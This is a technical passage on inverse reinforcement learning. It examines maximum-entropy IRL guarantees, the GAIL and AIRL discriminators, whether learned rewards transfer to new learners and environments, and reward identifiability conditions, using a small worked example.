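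Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also holds for the model's policy at the maximum. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, the policy's expected reward equals the demonstrations' average reward, even if the demonstrator was not soft-optimal. The policy is also the only soft-optimal one for the learned reward, so a new learner that optimises that reward with the same bonus learns the same behaviour.

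Suppose the observer of the small world knows every reward except θ, the one at TA. The gradient at temperature 1 is the share of demonstrations that go left minus the model's probability of going left. With plentiful demonstrations, that share is 0.9991. At θ = 0 the model goes left with probability 0.047, so the gradient is 0.952 and θ rises. The gradient is 0.118 at θ = 5, 0.0016 at θ = 9, and zero at θ = 10.

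With random dynamics, the soft values no longer cancel completely. Each step leaves a difference between the soft value of the state the demonstrator reached and the soft value it could expect. This difference is due to luck, and it averages out over unlimited data but not over a finite set of demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore distinguishes the likelihood from a closely related objective that leaves luck out, the best achievable soft return minus the demonstrations' average return. This second objective is always convex in the reward, so an algorithm that minimizes it by gradient descent cannot get stuck in a merely local minimum. The negative log-likelihood is not always convex. In an example with two states, two steps and a single demonstration, it is 1.29 for one reward and 1.48 for another, but 1.64 for the reward halfway between them.

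### What the guarantee requires

The results so far assume that the demonstrator is soft-optimal at a known temperature. Assuming the wrong temperature need not matter much, since it only rescales the fitted reward, apart from shaping, when the form of the reward is unrestricted. The fitted payments can be wrong if the form is restricted. In the example with one unknown payment, assuming a temperature of 2 gives θ = 17 instead of 10, although going left is still the better choice.

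Systematic mistakes are more serious. A demonstrator who wrongly believed the exits were swapped would go right, and the best-fitting reward would teach a learner to go right too. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow for a demonstrator whose score differs from that of the soft-optimal policy by at most some amount under every reward in the class. With a single demonstrator, their bound worsens by twice that amount, and more demonstrations do not reduce this added error.

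The reward class the algorithm searches must also contain a reward that explains the demonstrator's behavior. Suppose the only feature in the small world is the number of steps. Both routes take two steps, so every reward in the class makes them equally good. The best-fitting policy goes left half the time and earns 6.5 on average, however much data the observer collects. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for linear rewards, the error splits into a part that shrinks with more demonstrations and a part that depends on how well the policy produced by the best reward in the class can match the demonstrator.

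A larger reward class avoids this error but loses IRL's advantage over behavioural cloning. The same paper proves that if the candidate rewards are the logarithms of a set of policies, IRL and behavioural cloning over those policies are the same optimisation problem. IRL has the statistical advantage when a few reward parameters describe the task but the resulting policy is hard to describe directly. Behavioural cloning is the better choice when the policy is simple to describe and no reward in the class produces it.

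The guarantee also depends on coverage, since Lemma 3.6 assumes that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency. The factor 1/(ησ) grows with the inverse square of that minimum. One way to ensure coverage is to start some episodes in every state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* drops the requirement by measuring errors only over the episodes that the policies produce from the usual starting states.

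A finite sample can miss even states that the demonstrator does visit. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* shows that if the demonstrator reaches each of m states with probability at least p per episode, the chance that N episodes miss at least one of them is at most m(1 − p)^N. The demonstrator in the small world reaches B with probability 0.0009, so the observer needs about 5,050 demonstrations to push this bound below 5% for all five states.

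The algorithm must also solve a reinforcement learning problem every time it updates the reward, because the gradient contains the statistics of the soft-optimal policy. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) describes the usual structure as two loops. The inner loop trains a policy on the current reward, and the outer loop changes the reward to widen the gap between the demonstrator's return and the policy's.

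If the inner loop stops too early, the outer loop adjusts the reward to make up for an error in the policy. Suppose θ already has its true value of 10, but the half-trained policy goes left only half the time. The computed gradient is 0.499 instead of 0, and θ rises above 10. This does no harm in the small world, where a higher reward at TA still favours going left. In a larger problem, the rewards for behaviour that is hard to learn would grow too large relative to the others, by an amount that depends on the learner being trained. The learned reward would then depend on a particular policy, even though no policy appears in its formula. Adversarial methods face this problem throughout training, because they alternate between updating the reward and the policy without waiting for the policy to become optimal.

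### How many demonstrations are enough?

In the example with one unknown payment, 1,000 demonstrations can be too few to estimate the payment. The demonstrator goes right about once on average, and there is a 40% chance that it never does. If it never does, the likelihood keeps rising as θ grows, so no value of θ maximizes it. The learner would still go left, but the estimated payment would be meaningless. Analyses therefore limit the size of the reward or its parameters.

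Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give explicit numbers for an algorithm that searches all rewards whose absolute values sum to at most 1. In each iteration it finds a nearly optimal policy for the current reward and runs it to estimate how often it takes each action in each state. The algorithm then lowers the reward where the policy's frequency exceeds the demonstrator's and raises it where the frequency falls short. At the end it returns the average of all the rewards it tried. Their Theorem 4.1 covers several demonstrators. For one demonstrator, n states and k actions, the proof guarantees a demonstrator's loss of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, given

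- 128 · log(6nk/δ)/ε² demonstrations, each at least log(16/ε)/log(1/γ) steps long
- 256/ε² iterations, each with a policy that is optimal to within ε/4.

For 100 combinations of state and action, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 120,000 demonstrations and 25,600 iterations, each requiring about 250,000 trial runs of the current policy. The theorem generalises an earlier result by Syed and Schapire. It bounds only the demonstrator's loss, so bounding the learner's loss still requires multiplying by the very large factor from Lemma 3.6.

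Because ε appears squared, halving the demonstrator's loss takes four times as many demonstrations, so the loss falls in proportion to 1/√n for n demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by the same two authors, improves this to 1/n for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If this class contains the true reward and the dynamics are deterministic, then by standard large-sample theory the expected demonstrator's loss is about λd/(2n), where d is the number of features. With ten features, 1,000 demonstrations and temperature λ = 1, the expected loss is about 0.005.

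The paper also proves that, once n is large enough, the divergences in the two directions differ by at most a constant factor. The learner's loss then also falls as 1/n, without the factor of 10^17. But the required n can be large, because it grows as the objective becomes flatter around its minimum, and the objective is flat when the demonstrator rarely deviates. In the example with one unknown payment, the objective's curvature at θ = 10 is only 0.0009, the probability of going right, so n must be in the thousands even for a single parameter.

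The bound on the parameters allows for this flatness by weighting each error by the curvature in its direction, so a large error in θ counts for little if it barely changes the behaviour. The weighted squared error falls as 1/n, and no other method can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors when the dynamics are deterministic and the class contains the true reward.

These results assume independent episodes. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* instead treats the demonstrations as one long Markov chain, in which successive steps depend on one another. It estimates the policy by penalised maximum likelihood, then computes its least-squares reward and gives finite-sample error bounds for the result.

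Random dynamics make the problem harder because chance outcomes in the demonstrations add noise to the measured feature totals. Optimizing the convex objective then requires more demonstrations than maximizing the likelihood should in principle, but the likelihood may have several local optima. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* leaves open whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and computationally feasible in this case, even with few states and actions.

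## How does adversarial inverse reinforcement learning separate reward from policy?

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned whether maximum-entropy IRL's inner loop of reinforcement learning is necessary when the goal is only to imitate the demonstrator. Their algorithm, GAIL, trains the policy directly and does not produce a lasting reward. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), developed by Fu and colleagues, keeps GAIL's training loop but gives the discriminator a special form so that the user can extract a reward from it after training.

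### GAIL: imitation without a reward

GAIL works with the occupancy measure ρ_π(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s. This measure determines the policy in every state the policy reaches, so a learner with the demonstrator's occupancy measure behaves like the demonstrator. Ho and Ermon prove that maximum-entropy IRL over all possible rewards, followed by reinforcement learning on the result, produces exactly this learner. The reward for each state-action pair is the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint that the learner visits that pair as often as the demonstrator does. Someone who only wants the learner can therefore match the occupancy measures directly, without recovering the reward.

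An exact match is the wrong target when data are finite. In a large environment most combinations of state and action never appear in the demonstrations, and an exact match would forbid all of them. GAIL instead minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, a smoother measure of difference, and uses a discriminator D(s, a) to estimate it. The algorithm repeats three steps:

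1. Run the current policy to collect episodes.
2. Adjust the discriminator towards 1 on demonstrated steps and towards 0 on the learner's steps. (Ho and Ermon label them the other way round.)
3. Improve the policy by a small step, using −log(1 − D) as the reward.

If the learner stays fixed, the best possible discriminator is

D(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a)),

where ρ_E is the demonstrator's occupancy measure. The reward therefore compares the demonstrator with one particular learner. When their frequencies agree, D is one half everywhere, and the comparison has nothing left to report. For this reason, the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully count GAIL as IRL.

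The value of one half assumes training without an entropy bonus, which is how Ho and Ermon ran all but one of their tasks. With a bonus of weight λ, the learner converges to a policy π that is soft-optimal for the discriminator's reward at temperature λ, so the reward must equal λ log π plus shaping. The reward then keeps some information, but at the weight of 0.001 that Ho and Ermon tried on the remaining task, a difference of 7 in log-probability shrinks to 0.007, which a neural network's errors could easily hide.

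### The discriminator in AIRL

AIRL gives the discriminator this form:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)).

Here f is a neural network and π(a|s) is the current learner's own probability of the action, which the algorithm fills in. Training can adjust only f. The loop is otherwise like GAIL's: collect episodes, train D to separate them from the demonstrations, and improve the policy with any reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward for the policy step is log D − log(1 − D). Since 1 − D = π/(exp f + π), the denominators cancel:

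log D − log(1 − D) = log(exp f(s, a)/π(a|s)) = f(s, a) − log π(a|s).

The sum of −log π over an episode, averaged over the learner's behaviour, is the learner's entropy, so the learner maximises f plus an entropy bonus at temperature 1. The signal consists of −log π, which depends on the current learner's policy, and f, whose formula contains no policy. A new learner does not need the old learner's −log π, because it has its own entropy bonus.

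In the small world, the demonstrator goes right with probability 0.0009. The table gives the rewards at S for three learners, assuming the best possible discriminator in each case.

| Learner's probability of going right | GAIL's reward (left, right) | AIRL's training signal (left, right) | f (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10, 0.002 | 0.69, −6.31 | −0.0009, −7.0009 |
| 0.0001 | 0.69, 2.31 | −0.0008, 2.21 | −0.0009, −7.0009 |
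| 0.0009, like the demonstrator | 0.69, 0.69 | 0, 0 | −0.0009, −7.0009 |

When a learner goes right less often than the demonstrator, both GAIL and AIRL's full training signal give it a higher reward for going right. This corrects that learner but would mislead a new one. If GAIL's discriminator were frozen at that moment, going right would earn 4.6 over the whole episode and going left 1.4, so a new learner would go right and miss the 10 at the end of the left route. AIRL's f favours left by 7 at S whichever learner is in training, even once the learner matches the demonstrator and the full training signal is zero everywhere.

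### What f converges to

When D is one half everywhere, exp f must equal π. The learner's policy is then the demonstrator's, so

f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s),

which at temperature 1 is the demonstrator's soft advantage. Fu and colleagues also show that the path to this optimum resembles maximum-entropy IRL. The discriminator maximises the sum of log D over demonstrated steps plus the sum of log(1 − D) over the learner's steps, each averaged over episodes. Its gradient is

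average of Σ_t (1 − D)∇f in the demonstrations − expected Σ_t D∇f under π.

If the learner's probabilities equal exp f, both weights are one half. A policy with these probabilities is soft-optimal for f, so the expression equals half the maximum-entropy gradient with f as the reward. When the probabilities differ from exp f, the weights change the balance between the two terms. Fu and colleagues treat this change as a form of importance sampling, a standard correction for drawing samples from the wrong distribution.

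They state that the discriminator's gradient matches the maximum-entropy gradient once the learner is optimal for f, but this condition is too weak. Suppose f equals the small world's true rewards, including 10 for "go" at A. The soft-optimal learner for f behaves exactly like the demonstrator, so the maximum-entropy gradient is zero. But D for "go" at A is e^10/(e^10 + 1), or 0.99995, although the learner and the demonstrator take this step equally often. The discriminator's gradient for this step is therefore about −1, and it lowers f from 10 to 0, the logarithm of the probability of "go". All rewards with the same soft-optimal policy have the same likelihood, but AIRL's discriminator selects the log-policy from among them.

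Before the optimum, f also contains a trace of the learner. Setting the best possible discriminator equal to AIRL's form and solving for f gives

f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)),

where ρ(s) counts visits to a state. The last term rewards the learner for returning to states that it visits less often than the demonstrator does. Behavioural cloning has no such term, and this helps to explain why adversarial methods can recover from small errors that take a cloned policy into unfamiliar states. But the term depends on who is learning. With the fair-coin learner in the table, for example, f for "go" is 0.69 at A and −6.31 at B, although both would be 0 at the optimum. So f is policy-independent in the formula sense and, once frozen, in the frozen sense, but its values become independent of the learner only if training converges.

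### Splitting f into a reward and a shaping term

Because f converges to an advantage, it mixes the payment for a step with the value of where the step leads. Fu and colleagues therefore build f from two networks:

f(s, a, s') = g(s, a) + γh(s') − h(s).

The terms in h are potential-based shaping. h is meant to capture the state values, leaving the rewards in g. After training, the user keeps g and discards h. In the small world, if h equals the soft values (10.0009 at S, 10 at A and 0 elsewhere), then g equals the true rewards, which are 0 for left, 3 for right, 10 for "go" at A and 0 for "go" at B.

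However, the discriminator uses only the sum. If h is zero everywhere, g is the log-policy. If h is 7.0009 at S and zero elsewhere, g gives a reward of 7 for going left and zero for any other step, the same wrong reward that a mistaken assumption about known payoffs produced earlier. All three choices give the same f, so the discriminator classifies every step identically. An unrestricted g can offset any h, so the split alone does not identify the reward. The split becomes useful when the designer restricts g to depend only on the state. Fu and colleagues prove that this restriction recovers a state-only true reward up to a constant under certain conditions on the dynamics.

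In the demonstrator's environment, the three versions of g have the same optimal policy, so a new learner could use any of them, or f, which differs from each only by shaping. In theory, then, AIRL produces a reward that is policy-independent in the outcome sense, provided training converges and covers every state the new learner may reach.

### Can a new learner train on the result?

Answering this question requires the retraining test that McKinney and colleagues applied to rewards learned from comparisons. The score of the policy that AIRL trains is not enough, because that policy received a different reward at every stage. It may have learned to run by training on an early version of f that no longer exists.

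In *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026) ran this test on simulated control tasks. They froze each learned reward network and trained new policies on it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using new random seeds. They compared AIRL, their own method TRIRL, and NEAR, which learns a reward from the demonstrations before any policy training begins. A score of 1 corresponds to the demonstrator and 0 to a random policy.

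| Task | TRIRL, original → retrained | AIRL, original → retrained | NEAR, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Maze | 1.03 → 0.98 | 0.45 → 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Ant | 0.91 → 0.63 | 0.59 → 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Half Cheetah | 0.83 → 0.70 | 0.39 → 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Hopper | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.68 → 0.12 | 0.22 |

On three of the four tasks, new policies trained on AIRL's reward scored 0.12 or less. Hopper, a one-legged robot, is the clearest case because AIRL's original policy was better than TRIRL's there. New policies trained on AIRL's reward nevertheless kept only 18% of AIRL's original score, while those trained on TRIRL's reward kept 73% of TRIRL's. Diwan and colleagues attribute the drop to the adversarial reward being "local". The discriminator learns from the current policy's episodes, so it only has to indicate how that policy should change next. A "global" reward is one that a policy can optimise from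 any starting point. Ho and Ermon had themselves described GAIL's discriminator as a "local cost function".

The experiment leaves some doubt about how much of the gap comes from adversarial training. Diwan and colleagues used a variant of TRIRL whose reward is linear in the output of a feature encoder, and they report elsewhere that well-chosen features can greatly improve a learned reward. They do not specify whether the frozen AIRL reward was f, g or the full training signal, which should fail by design. AIRL's original policies were also poor on most tasks, so its rewards may have been bad for reasons unrelated to retraining. The results also vary widely between seeds, and the retrained AIRL score on Half Cheetah is 0.08 with a spread of 0.28.

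No learner influences NEAR's reward, so its training and retraining scores must be equal. But that score is only 0.09 on Half Cheetah, which shows that keeping the learner out of the reward's training does not make the reward good. TRIRL's new policies also scored lower than its original ones on every task, by almost a third on Ant.

*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows a related weakness in a simple task where a point has to reach a goal in the middle of a square, with four demonstrations that start from different places. A useful reward would rise towards the goal from every direction. Maximum-entropy methods learned rewards that are high only close to the demonstrated paths, so new policies starting elsewhere had little to guide them. For AIRL, Szot and colleagues trained the new policies on g, without the shaping term, so leftover −log π cannot explain the result. They attribute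 it to the maximum-entropy objective, which raises the reward on demonstrated states relative to the learner's states but does not specify the reward in between. The formula for f has the same gap, because both occupancy measures are zero where neither the demonstrator nor the learner goes, and the data therefore put no constraint on f there.

### Rewards learned without the adversarial game

TRIRL, the method in the retraining test, still uses a discriminator, but only to estimate the logarithm of ρ_E/ρ_π. It adds each estimate to a running average instead of using the latest one alone. If r_i is the current reward and π_i its soft-optimal policy, the provisional new reward is

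r̃ = (1 − ε) r_i + ε β log(ρ_E/ρ_π),

where ε is the step size and β sets the weight of matching the demonstrator relative to entropy. A large β also magnifies the small mismatch that remains at the optimum, so the reward does not fade away as GAIL's does.

Classical IRL would now have to find the soft-optimal policy for r̃ from scratch. Diwan and colleagues avoid this by letting the policy move only a short distance and then correcting the reward to fit. Suppose the learner pays a penalty of η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π_i. Written out, the penalty adds η log π_i to the reward and η to the weight of the entropy bonus. Dividing everything by 1 + η leaves an ordinary entropy-regularised problem with the reward

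(r̃ + η log π_i)/(1 + η).

Since log π_i equals r_i plus shaping, the learner is soft-optimal for (r̃ + η r_i)/(1 + η), the reward that a smaller step of ε/(1 + η) would have produced. The algorithm stores this corrected reward. In the exact version, the policy at each step is fully optimal for the reward stored with it, a property adversarial training lacks. When Diwan and colleagues removed the correction but kept the averaging, performance dropped. They acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold exactly for neural networks, whose estimates of the visit ratio contain errors.

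*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* instead limits how far the reward can move. When the reward changes only slightly, the old policy closely approximates the new soft-optimal one. The paper proves that the true log-likelihood of the demonstrations is at least the value computed with the old policy minus C times the largest change in any reward entry. Maximising this lower bound cannot reduce the likelihood, as long as each policy is exactly optimal. But C is so large that it would permit only tiny steps. With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the formula gives about 111,000. The practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces C with an adjustable penalty and each exact policy with a few rounds of policy improvement, which makes it faster but removes the guarantee.

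With a single demonstration per task, PIRO's policies scored 5,967 on Ant, compared with 5,926 for the demonstrator, 997 for GAIL and 991 for AIRL. However, these policies were trained together with the reward. The paper's only test of a reused reward is on LunarLander with added wind, where the new policy mostly landed successfully but sometimes failed. The paper does not report retraining in the original environment, so the evidence for its claim of better reward recovery is mainly imitation performance.

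IQ-Learn, a method by Garg and colleagues, removes the contest between reward and policy by learning only a soft Q-function. The policy follows from Q directly, because the probability of an action is proportional to exp Q at temperature 1, and so does the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s')].

According to *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, IQ-Learn and several methods with explicit rewards all maximise versions of the same likelihood. IQ-Learn needs less computation because it trains one function where others train two. But Diwan and colleagues point out that recovering the reward from Q requires a model of the dynamics to compute the next state's expected value. Anyone who wants to give the reward to a new learner has to obtain this model or use noisy estimates from single steps.

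Szot and colleagues change the objective. Their method, BC-IRL, lets the policy take one improvement step on the current reward, then measures how far the policy's actions are from the demonstrator's. It differentiates this error through the improvement step to find how the reward should change. Because the step uses episodes from the learner's own exploration, the reward is also trained away from the demonstrations. On two robotic control tasks, in the hardest tests with new starting positions or goals, policies trained on the resulting rewards succeeded more than twice as often as the baselines. But BC-IRL starts each improvement step from the previous policy and does not retrain from scratch. It optimises the reward to help the current learner take its next step. That criterion is itself local, so the method's good results with new policies are an empirical finding and do not follow from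 the objective.

A more radical option is to exclude the learner from the reward's training altogether. Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025), in *SR-Reward*, compute a reward from the demonstrator's successor representation. For each state and action, this is a vector M(s, a) of the discounted future visits to be expected if the demonstrator continues from there. With features φ in place of individual states, it satisfies

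M(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ E[M(s', a')].

The reward is the length of the vector M(s, a). Neural networks tend to overestimate rewards for unfamiliar inputs, so the method also adds noise to demonstrated steps and trains the network to give the altered steps lower rewards.

Azad and colleagues gave this reward to two offline algorithms, which learn from recorded data without acting in the environment. Both did about as well with it as with the true reward on most of the eight tasks where the true reward was available. On Hopper, the first algorithm scored 108 with the learned reward and 111 with the true one, and the second scored 110 with either. On a simulated hammering task, the second scored 117 with the learned reward but only 71 with the true one.

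These results show that one method can work for different learners, but they are weak evidence that the reward defines the task. The learners' data came from demonstrations, and behavioural cloning, which uses no reward, scored about as well on most of those eight tasks. It did most clearly worse on two harder manipulation tasks, including turning a tap, where it scored 20 and the algorithms with the learned reward scored 35 and 52. Azad and colleagues also warn against using the reward for online exploration, because their correction works only near the demonstrations and a learner could find overestimated rewards further away.

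The small world shows a further weakness in the formula. Going left from S leads to one more step, "go" at A, and going right leads to one more step, "go" at B. If each state-action pair has its own feature, both successor representation vectors contain two ones and have length √2, so the formula gives both routes the same reward at S. The successor representation counts what happens after a step, not how often the demonstrator takes that step. Any preference for the demonstrator's choice has to come from the learned features or from the correction for unfamiliar steps.

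### The case for adversarial training

A local signal is no disadvantage to someone who wants a policy and will never reuse the reward. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks with demonstrations of about 50 steps each. On the harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, however few demonstrations it had. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the demonstrator with every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60%. Cloning needed less data than GAIL only on Reacher, a simple arm task. GAIL avoids the inner loop of classical IRL, but it still needed about as much interaction with the environment as an ordinary learner with the true reward.

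Fu and colleagues found that extracting a reward need not make imitation worse. With 50 demonstrations per task, the average scores were:

| | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
| AIRL | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| AIRL with a state-only reward | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Demonstrator | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |
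| Random policy | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | 988.4 |

Chelsea Finn and colleagues had earlier proposed applying the same kind of discriminator to whole episodes. When Fu and colleagues implemented this method, it scored −670.7 on Half-Cheetah, far below a random policy, because a discriminator for whole episodes overfits easily. Much of AIRL's practical success thus comes from applying the discriminator to one step at a time.

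Later comparisons are less favourable. Across all their imitation tasks, Diwan and colleagues report an average of 0.79 for TRIRL, 0.33 for GAIL and 0.17 for AIRL, where the demonstrator scores 1 and the best and worst quarters of the results are discarded. Their demonstrators were much stronger, scoring 5,050 on Half Cheetah instead of 1,811. They also removed an accidental advantage of GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), which is always positive. In a task that ends when the robot falls over, this reward favours staying upright even if the discriminator outputs one half for every step. Diwan and colleagues also learned a reward for the state after the end of an episode, so surviving no longer automatically increased the total reward. Some of the success of earlier adversarial methods may have come from this bias rather than from what they had learned about the task.

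Adversarial methods still require less computation. On Ant, GAIL took 51 seconds per million steps and AIRL took 67, compared with 82 for TRIRL with its usual store of about a hundred past discriminators. Averaged over tasks, TRIRL used 7.6 gigabytes of graphics memory, while GAIL used 1.1 and AIRL used 1.3. PIRO needed 96 to 178 seconds per iteration and AIRL needed 5 to 8, although PIRO's developers argue that it makes up for this by converging in fewer iterations. GAIL can also perform better. In the tests with a single demonstration, it scored 3,536 on Hopper, compared with 3,362 for PIRO and 14 for AIRL.

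Making a reward reusable can also worsen imitation. Restricting g to the state makes AIRL's split informative, but it lowered AIRL's score on Half-Cheetah from 1,840 to 892, below the random policy's 988. Fu and colleagues therefore left the reward unrestricted for their main imitation results and restricted it only when they wanted to reuse it.

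## When does a reward that depends only on the state survive a change of environment?

In the demonstrator's own environment, a new learner can use any of the rewards that AIRL's split might produce, but the choice matters once the dynamics change. Suppose we swap the two actions at S in the small world, so that "left" now leads to B and "right" leads to A. Each state still gives the same reward on arrival, so the agent should go right to get 10 instead of left to get 3.

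The table compares the true reward in the swapped world with two shaped versions that both use the old optimal values as the potential. The "stored" version keeps one number per state and action from the old world. The "recomputed" version recalculates the shaping from the state that each step now reaches.

| Step after the swap | True reward | Stored | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, left (to B) | 3 | 0 | −7 |
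| S, right (to A) | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| A, go | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B, go | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for going left | 3 | 0 | −7 |
| Total for going right | 10 | −7 | 0 |

With the stored reward, the learner still goes left and earns 3. The true reward depends only on the states the agent reaches, so with it the learner goes right and earns 10. The recomputed reward also makes going right better, by the same margin of 7.

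Fu and colleagues want AIRL to produce disentangled rewards, which have the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set. They prove one theorem about when a state-only reward is disentangled for all dynamics, and another that rules this out for every other kind of reward.

### Decomposability and Theorem 5.1

The first theorem requires the environment where the demonstrations take place to have decomposable dynamics, meaning that every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

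Theorem 5.1 assumes decomposable dynamics and a true reward r(s) that depends only on the state. If IRL finds a state-only reward r'(s) with the same soft-optimal policy, the theorem states that r' is disentangled for all dynamics. Since two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy differ only by potential shaping, some function f of the state satisfies

r'(s) = r(s) + γ E[f(s')] − f(s).

E[f(s')] is the only term in the equation that could vary with the action, so it must be the same for every action available in s. If each action leads to a single state, f must have the same value at every state reachable from s in one step. Because the links connect all the states in the environment, f is a constant c, and r' differs from r only by the constant (1 − γ)c.

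This constant is harmless if episodes never end or all have the same length. Otherwise it can reward the agent merely for surviving, as GAIL's always-positive reward does.

The small world is not decomposable. S can lead to A or B, so those two are linked, but A leads only to TA and B only to TB. (The theorem's r(s) rewards the agent for the state it is in, while the small world gives reward on arrival, but without discounting the totals are the same as long as the end states are also rewarded.) An observer could therefore move the 10 from TA to A without changing any behaviour. The resulting reward depends only on the state and fits the demonstrations perfectly. It also passes the test of swapping the actions at S, because A still leads to TA. But if the exits are swapped instead, so that A leads to TB and B to TA, a learner using this reward goes left for a 10 at A that isn't there. It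 earns 0, when going right would earn 13.

A state-only reward can thus survive one change of environment but not another. Fu and colleagues mention that letting the agent stay put in every state can make an environment decomposable, provided the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. In the small world, a "wait" action would link all five states, because A could then lead to A or TA, and B to B or TB. The demonstrator's choice of whether to wait at A would show how it values A compared with TA.

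For deterministic dynamics, the same argument shows that AIRL's two networks separate as intended. If f, now meaning AIRL's learned function, equals the advantage r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), then g must equal r and h must equal V, each up to a constant. With random dynamics, f may be unable to equal the advantage. Gleave and Toyer point out that two actions may both be able to reach s' from s but have different advantages, so no function of s and s' alone can equal both. Fu and colleagues suggest treating f in such environments as a single-sample estimate of the advantage.

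### Random dynamics need a stronger condition

Theorem 5.1 itself also fails under some random dynamics. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) describes an environment where every action leads to every state with equal probability. One state has a reward 10 higher than the others. Because actions don't affect which state comes next, the soft-optimal policy chooses all actions equally often, as it would if every state had the same reward.

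Kim and colleagues use this example to correct a common formula for the probability of an episode, and it is also a counterexample to Theorem 5.1. All the states are linked, and the constant reward depends only on the state and produces the demonstrator's policy. Yet in a new environment where actions matter, the constant reward gives a learner no incentive to reach the state with the higher true reward. The proof fails because it requires every successor of a state to have the same f, while the equation requires only that the average of f over successors be the same for every action.

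Cao and colleagues make a similar criticism using an environment with only one action. All its states can be linked, but watching an agent that has no choices provides no information. They replace decomposability with an exact condition. Fix one action a_0 and subtract its transition matrix from that of every other action. A state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the only vectors that all these differences send to zero are constant. This means that for every non-constant function of the state, the choice of action changes the function's expected next value in at least one state.

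Cao and colleagues prove that, in two cases, the reward is identifiable if and only if all states are linked. In the first, the dynamics are deterministic. In the second, each state has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states, so a weighted combination of actions can isolate each next state.

In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose a different replacement, the condition that P − I has rank n − 1. Here P contains the transition probabilities averaged over the demonstrator's choice of action, I is the identity matrix, and n is the number of states. In their example, the middle of three states leads to each of the three with probability 1/3, and the other two lead only to themselves. All three states are linked, but P − I has rank 1, so they conclude that AIRL cannot recover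 a disentangled reward there.

But P does not contain enough information to decide this. Suppose the middle state has three actions, each leading with certainty to a different state, and the demonstrator uses them equally often. The links then force f to be constant, and the reward is identifiable despite the low rank. If the middle state instead has one action that leads to each of those three states with equal probability, P is the same but the demonstrations contain no information about the reward. The rank condition can also hold when the reward is not identifiable, as it does in some environments with a single action.

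This also weakens the argument in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Zhang, Zhou and Zhou show there that large random environments almost always meet the rank condition. They draw each row of P at random and prove that P − I has one singular value of zero, while all the others approach 1 as the number of states grows. (A singular value near zero would mean that some change to the input barely affects the output.) They conclude from this that AIRL's framework is sound and that poor transfer must come from the reinforcement learning algorithm used with it.

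Identification depends on the difference between two actions' matrices, and their own estimates imply that this difference behaves very differently. If each action's matrix is drawn independently in this way, the largest singular value of the difference is about 2.8/√n, or 0.06 for 2,500 states. The reward would usually be identifiable in principle, but the agent's choices would hardly affect where it goes, so its behaviour would reveal little about the reward.

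All these conditions assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a related condition, for two demonstrators in different environments, no longer guarantees transfer when the observer has only demonstrations.

### A deadline can replace the state-only restriction

Kim and colleagues also study rewards that may depend on the action. They assume deterministic dynamics, a soft-optimal demonstrator and a known number of steps. At temperature 1 and with a fixed starting state, the probability of an episode is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The observer can therefore calculate the difference in total reward between any two possible episodes. Each difference gives an equation in the rewards of individual steps, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant if all solutions to these equations differ only by a constant.

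The small world has only two episodes, so the equations determine only that left gives 7 more total reward than right. Environments with loops constrain the reward further. Cao and colleagues, who extend the result to random dynamics, give an example with three states, X, Y and Z. X can lead to Y or Z, Y leads to X, and Z leads to Y, so the agent can return to X in two steps or three. Because these lengths have no common factor, the agent can combine the loops in many ways to fill the available time. A deadline of seven steps is enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

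The deadline helps because the demonstrator's policy changes as time runs out while the reward stays the same. Near the end, the demonstrator's choices depend mostly on immediate rewards, while earlier they depend more on future rewards. Comparing early and late choices separates the reward from the value of the next state. But the observer must know the deadline and be right that the reward does not change over time.

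### Do only state-only rewards transfer?

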